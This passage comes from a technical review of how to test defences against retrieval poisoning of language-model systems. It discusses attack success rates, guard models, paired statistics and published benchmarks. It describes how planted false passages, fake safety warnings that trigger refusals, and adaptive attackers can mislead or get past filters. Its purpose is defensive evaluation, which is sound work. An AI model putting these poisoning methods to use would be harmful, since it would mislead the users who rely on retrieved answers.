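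Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that make the system refuse when the retrieval scores look unusual, with thresholds set to flag 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the two best detectors stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages, they stopped none of the 96 such answers, because every retrieved passage was planted and none stood out.

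The test did not establish how much TrustRAG worsens answers for honest users. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 of the undefended system's. A tester who dropped the unclassified answers would be judging TrustRAG on about a quarter of the questions.

### Comparing the same questions in pairs

All four runs use the same questions, so a tester can compare the answers to each question across runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons because they reduce the uncertainty in the difference between runs. Much of the variation in scores comes from some questions being harder than others, and pairing removes that variation.

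For results that are either success or failure, the usual choice is McNemar's exact test. It uses only the questions whose outcome changed, b prevented errors and c introduced ones. If the filter had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so

p = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of b and c), where X follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½

The formula applies when b and c differ; when they are equal, p is 1. In the HotpotQA test with one planted passage, the cautious prompt prevented 7 errors and introduced 19, which gives p = 0.029. A tester who treated 60 and 72 as results from two unrelated sets of 100 questions would get a p of about 0.07 and might dismiss the harm as chance.

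The test assumes that questions are independent, but Dahal and Xiong's questions shared planted passages in groups of ten, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole groups. These intervals are approximate because each dataset had only ten groups.

Answers can also change without a filter, because language models don't always answer the same way twice. In the thesis, 8 of 72 questions had different outcomes in two batches of the same test. Running the unfiltered system twice shows how many "prevented" and "introduced" errors arise by chance. When a tester compares several filters, some differences can also look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired tests to that case.

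### A results table for a guard model

The table below has a row for each run of a guard model, and each row should total 100% of the questions. Answers that an output guard withholds belong under "Refused or withheld". The tester should also report the numbers of prevented and introduced errors, N and H with their intervals, how often the retriever returned a planted passage before filtering, and how well the judge agreed with people in each run.

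| Run | Correct | Attacker's answer | Other wrong answer | Refused or withheld | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no guard | … | … | … | … | … |
| Clean, guard | … | … | … | … | … |
| Attacked, no guard | … | … | … | … | … |
| Attacked, guard | … | … | … | … | … |

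## What should a test of these defences contain?

The four-run comparison shows whether a filter helped against one set of attacks, on one set of questions and documents. Changing the attacks, questions or documents can reverse the result. To test a content-safety filter against misinformation, a tester needs plain false statements and true passages on the same topics, in realistic proportions, as well as attacks that the filter's developers have not seen. Each of the main published test sets provides only part of this.

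### Which attacks, and how many planted passages

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences. Six of the attacks try to make the system refuse, two plant commands to the model, and only five rely on false statements. An average over all 13 is therefore a poor measure of how well a defence stops misinformation. For example, InstructRAG, a defence that asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer, cut the success rate of one refusal attack on Natural Questions from 87% to almost zero, but cut that of PoisonedRAG, a misinformation attack, only from 62% to 57%.

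The number of planted passages also matters. The benchmark's retrieval scores imply that it planted five per question, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues planted one. Both teams used Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini and the same retriever, and retrieved five passages per question. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Attack | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, five planted | 62 | 5 | 31 |
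| PoisonedRAG, one planted | 49 | 43 | 13 |
| CorruptRAG-AK, five planted | 88 | 4 | 26 |
| CorruptRAG-AK, one planted | 79 | 66 | 13 |

TrustRAG, which removes clusters of passages, worked much better than RobustRAG against five planted passages, but RobustRAG, which reads each passage separately, worked better against one. Different scoring methods may explain part of this. Zhurekbay and colleagues used string matching, while the benchmark used a judge model. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, TrustRAG looked far weaker when scored by string matching than by a judge model. A test should vary the number of planted passages and keep the scoring the same.

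Attack strength also depends on which model writes the planted passages. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to keep costs down. When GPT-4.1 wrote the PoisonedRAG passages instead, the attack's success rate against the same answering model rose from 62% to 84%. A defence that works against GPT-4o-mini's passages might do worse against an attacker who pays for a stronger model.

### How much true text competes with the attack

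In the original Natural Questions collection, the retriever usually returned only one passage that supported the correct answer, even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore made two larger versions of each collection, one with 5 extra correct passages for every target question and one with 30. The table shows the Natural Questions results in percent. The planted shares come from the benchmark's retrieval scores.

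| Correct passages added | PoisonedRAG success | Planted share of retrieved text | CorruptRAG-AK success | Planted share of retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| 5 | 11 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 | 19 | 20 | 17 |

Adding correct passages weakened most of the attacks, partly because these passages took retrieval slots from planted ones. CorruptRAG-AK held up best. With five correct passages added, it succeeded more than four times as often as PoisonedRAG, although its planted passages filled slightly fewer of the slots.

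The experiment probably overstates how much protection an ordinary collection would give. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra passages, and each one began with the user's exact question, which helped it rank as highly as the planted text. Real web pages rarely match a question so closely. On an obscure subject, there may also be only one correct page.

TrustRAG had a different problem when correct text was plentiful. Its accuracy was often more than 20% below that of an undefended system that was not under attack, and the loss was clearest in the enlarged collections. In the team's logs, TrustRAG's first stage often deleted all five retrieved passages, even when all were clean. A test therefore needs some questions with little correct text, where attacks are strongest, and some with plenty, where a cluster filter may reduce accuracy the most.

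### Realistic misinformation and invented answers

For attacks that promote a wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose a random answer that differed from the correct one. They illustrate this type of attack with a system that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. Such answers are easy to score, but they are not much like the misinformation people circulate, and a model that knows the subject may easily reject them. Most of the questions are factual trivia or ordinary web searches, so a guard model would probably pass nearly all the passages, both planted and clean. The benchmark would then give little information about how the guard behaves on medical or political subjects.

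Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, used 100 questions about Chinese news articles from August and September 2024. Their test set has four types of attack:

- "Silver noise" floods the system with repetitive text that contains only part of the answer.
- "Soft ads" insert promotional claims into genuine passages.
- "White denial of service" uses a false safety warning to make the model refuse.
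- "Inter-context conflict" changes facts in a genuine passage so that it contradicts the others.

Only the conflict attack is a misinformation attack in the sense used here. Human annotators wrote the false versions, changing as little as possible. For example, a proposal to broaden participation in a programme becomes one to narrow it. These edits are much more like the planted grapefruit leaflets than a random answer to a trivia question is. Because the facts came from recent news, the models of the time also had little chance of answering from memory, though models with later training data may now know some of them.

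SafeRAG has limits as a test of guard models. By default, its conflict attack supplies two passages, one of them planted, so it represents a heavily poisoned context. Liang and colleagues tested two processing steps, neither of them a guard model. One, which compresses the retrieved text, made answers worse under the conflict attack because it removed details of the disagreement, but it helped against soft ads and false safety warnings. A single average for "RAG security" would have hidden the harm.

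*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used misleading text that no attacker had planted. Its test set, RAGuard, has the same name as the unrelated defence by Kumar and colleagues. The test set contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts based on those of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions.

GPT-4 labelled the documents by judging each claim using one document at a time. A document counted as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so the label describes the document's effect on a model. GPT-4 labelled 11% of the documents misleading, 16% supporting and the rest unrelated. Zeng and colleagues note that the misleading documents rarely contain explicit falsehoods and usually mislead through framing or omission.

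This makes RAGuard realistic but unsuitable for measuring how well a filter detects false statements. A filter that correctly passed a true but one-sided post would seem to have missed an attack. RAGuard is better suited to measuring whether a filter helps the system reach the right verdict.

All eight models that Zeng and colleagues tested were less accurate with retrieved documents than without them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.9% with five retrieved documents, and to 46.0% when it received only misleading ones. The second fall is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers chose documents that had misled a closely related model.

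They also tested Corrective RAG, a published method for handling poor retrieval. Llama 2 scored 50.6% without documents and 37.2% with the documents and this defence. They report no run with the same documents and no defence, which the four-run design would require, so the defence may have raised the score, lowered it or made no difference.

| Test set | Source of the misleading text | Subject | Best use |
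|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by Zhang and colleagues | Mostly a language model arguing for a random wrong answer | Trivia and web searches | Comparing many attacks and defences |
| SafeRAG, conflict attack only | People who altered facts in news passages | Chinese news | Testing against subtle false statements |
| RAGuard | Reddit users | US politics | Testing accuracy with naturally misleading text |

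### Matched true and false passages

None of these sets directly tests whether a guard model with a hazard taxonomy can tell false passages from true ones, but a matched-pair test could. The design below is inferred from the equal-score argument, not taken from a published study.

For each question, the tester prepares one true and one false passage with the same topic, length, tone and apparent type of source. The passages should differ only in the claim and the wording it requires. The same person or model should write or rewrite both. Otherwise, a filter could tell them apart by detecting machine-written text, as the classifier by Kumar and colleagues may have done.

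The guard then reads each passage separately. Suppose there are n pairs. In b of them, the guard flags only the false passage, and in c of them, only the true one. Pairs in which it flags both or neither do not affect the difference between the two rates, so

recall − false positive rate = (b − c) / n

If the guard responds only to topic and tone, b and c should be about equal. If it can detect the false claims, b should be larger. If c is larger, the guard removes true passages more often than false ones and could help an attacker.

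The tester should report results for sensitive and neutral topics separately, and divide the sensitive topics by whether the truth or the falsehood sounds more alarming. The table gives predictions for two hypothetical guards.

| Type of pair | Example of the false claim | Guard that reacts to alarming words | Guard that knows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, truth more alarming | A medicine is safe with grapefruit | c larger | b larger |
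| Sensitive, falsehood more alarming | A vaccine has killed hundreds of people | b larger | b larger |
| Neutral | A treaty has the wrong date | Almost no flags | b larger |

Combining the groups could hide both effects. If the first guard had a difference of −10 percentage points on the first group and +10 on the second, the average would be zero, and the guard would seem harmless.

The test needs enough pairs to detect modest differences. Suppose a group has 200 pairs, and the guard flags only the false passage in 5 of them and only the true one in 15. Recall is then 5 percentage points below the false positive rate, and McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.041. With 50 pairs, the same proportions would leave only 5 pairs in which the guard flags just one passage, far too few to distinguish the difference from chance.

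SafeRAG's conflict passages could provide some of the pairs, since each is an edited version of a genuine passage. The health questions used by Amirshahi and colleagues could supply sensitive topics, although the tester would have to rewrite the helpful and harmful documents to match in style. The tester could then use the same passages in the four-run design, because a difference in flagging rates alone does not show that more answers are wrong.

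### When planted passages are rare

A matched-pair test contains equal numbers of true and false passages, which is an efficient way to measure recall and the false positive rate. But most passages that a real system retrieves are clean. If π is the share of passages that are planted, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are false alarms = f(1 − π) / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

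The table shows the formula's results per 1,000 passages for a filter with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Planted share | Planted passages flagged | Clean passages flagged | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 17% |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 64% |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 95% |

The filter has the same recall and false positive rate in all three rows, and only the mix of passages changes. Those two rates can therefore carry over from a balanced test if the passages are otherwise similar. F1 and the share of flags that are correct depend on the mix, which is why the trained detector by Yin and colleagues had a lower F1 on a realistic one.

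The share of misleading documents in a typical collection is probably much lower than the 11% in RAGuard, because Zeng and colleagues found RAGuard's misleading documents by searching for disputed political claims. One in ten is therefore probably too high for a realistic test.

Attackers are also unlikely to spread planted passages evenly over questions. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions from five passages each, and an attacker has planted two passages for each of 10 questions. The same filter would catch about 10 of the 20 planted passages and remove nearly 5,000 clean ones. If its errors were independent, about 41% of the other questions would lose at least one passage.

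Flagging a clean passage could do little harm if the other passages contain the same information or the system finds replacements. It would do a lot of harm if the system refused to answer whenever the filter flagged something. A test should therefore include many ordinary questions with no attack and a smaller set of attacked ones, and report the results for each set separately. Measuring a low false positive rate also requires many clean passages. Even if a filter flagged none of 300, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

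### New attacks and attackers who know the filter

A filter can do well in a test because its developers designed or trained it for the attacks in that test. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) examined this in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* using RAGDefender, a published filter that looks for clusters of related text. They had a language model write fluent false evidence about real claims from two fact-checking datasets. RAGDefender caught 27% to 38% of the planted sentences, compared with a previously reported detection figure of 94%.

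The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Qazi and colleagues describe the 94% as detection accuracy, which would normally also count clean passages that the filter correctly kept. The new result is still poor. In their set-up, filtering reduced 20 retrieved sentences to 10, so deleting half at random would have caught about 50% of the planted ones.

One part of the team's own defence, which looked for sentences with unusual vocabulary, did even worse when they tested it alone, catching 17% to 27% of the planted text. Qazi and colleagues report that it mostly removed genuine evidence, so it is a real example of a filter that raises the planted share of what remains. Combined with a second signal, it helped the full defence catch 70% to 86%. The team planted false evidence only in the material used to train a fact-checking classifier, so these results show how much planted text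 the defence detects, not how often an attack succeeds when a user asks a question.

Guard models can also do much worse on unfamiliar material. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The guards were less accurate on the new prompts, but only 10 of those were harmless, compared with about 500 of the public ones, so a guard that let almost everything through would score much better on the public set.

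The published totals let us estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught, assuming it handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets. The table gives percentages.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |
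| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |

Qwen3Guard's fall was real and very large. Llama Guard's apparent fall came almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts, since it caught few harmful prompts in either set. Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts during training, but the new prompts also differed in style, and the study can't separate these explanations. The study tested harmful requests rather than false passages, so it supports using new test material but can't be used to estimate how well guards handle misinformation.

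Testing a filter on new attacks still doesn't show how it handles an attacker who adapts to it. Qazi and colleagues did not adapt their false evidence to any defence, which they call the easier setting, and they name adaptive attacks as the most pressing next test. A tester could withhold some types of attack from the filter's developers, then ask a separate team with full knowledge of the filter to get the same false claims past it. The tester should report recall separately for familiar, unfamiliar and adaptive attacks, and measure attack success for each, because passages altered to avoid a filter may be less persuasive or harder to retrieve.

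A test should also use more than one answering model. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks and five defences and found that none was strongest throughout. One of the defences, AstuteRAG, has the model combine the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before answering. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of their DenialRAG attack from 69% to 8% with GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 77% with the much smaller Mistral-7B. RobustRAG cut it to 15% with GPT-5.2 and 17% with Mistral-7B. A tester who used only GPT-5.2 would have chosen AstuteRAG over RobustRAG, even though AstuteRAG did little to protect Mistral-7B.
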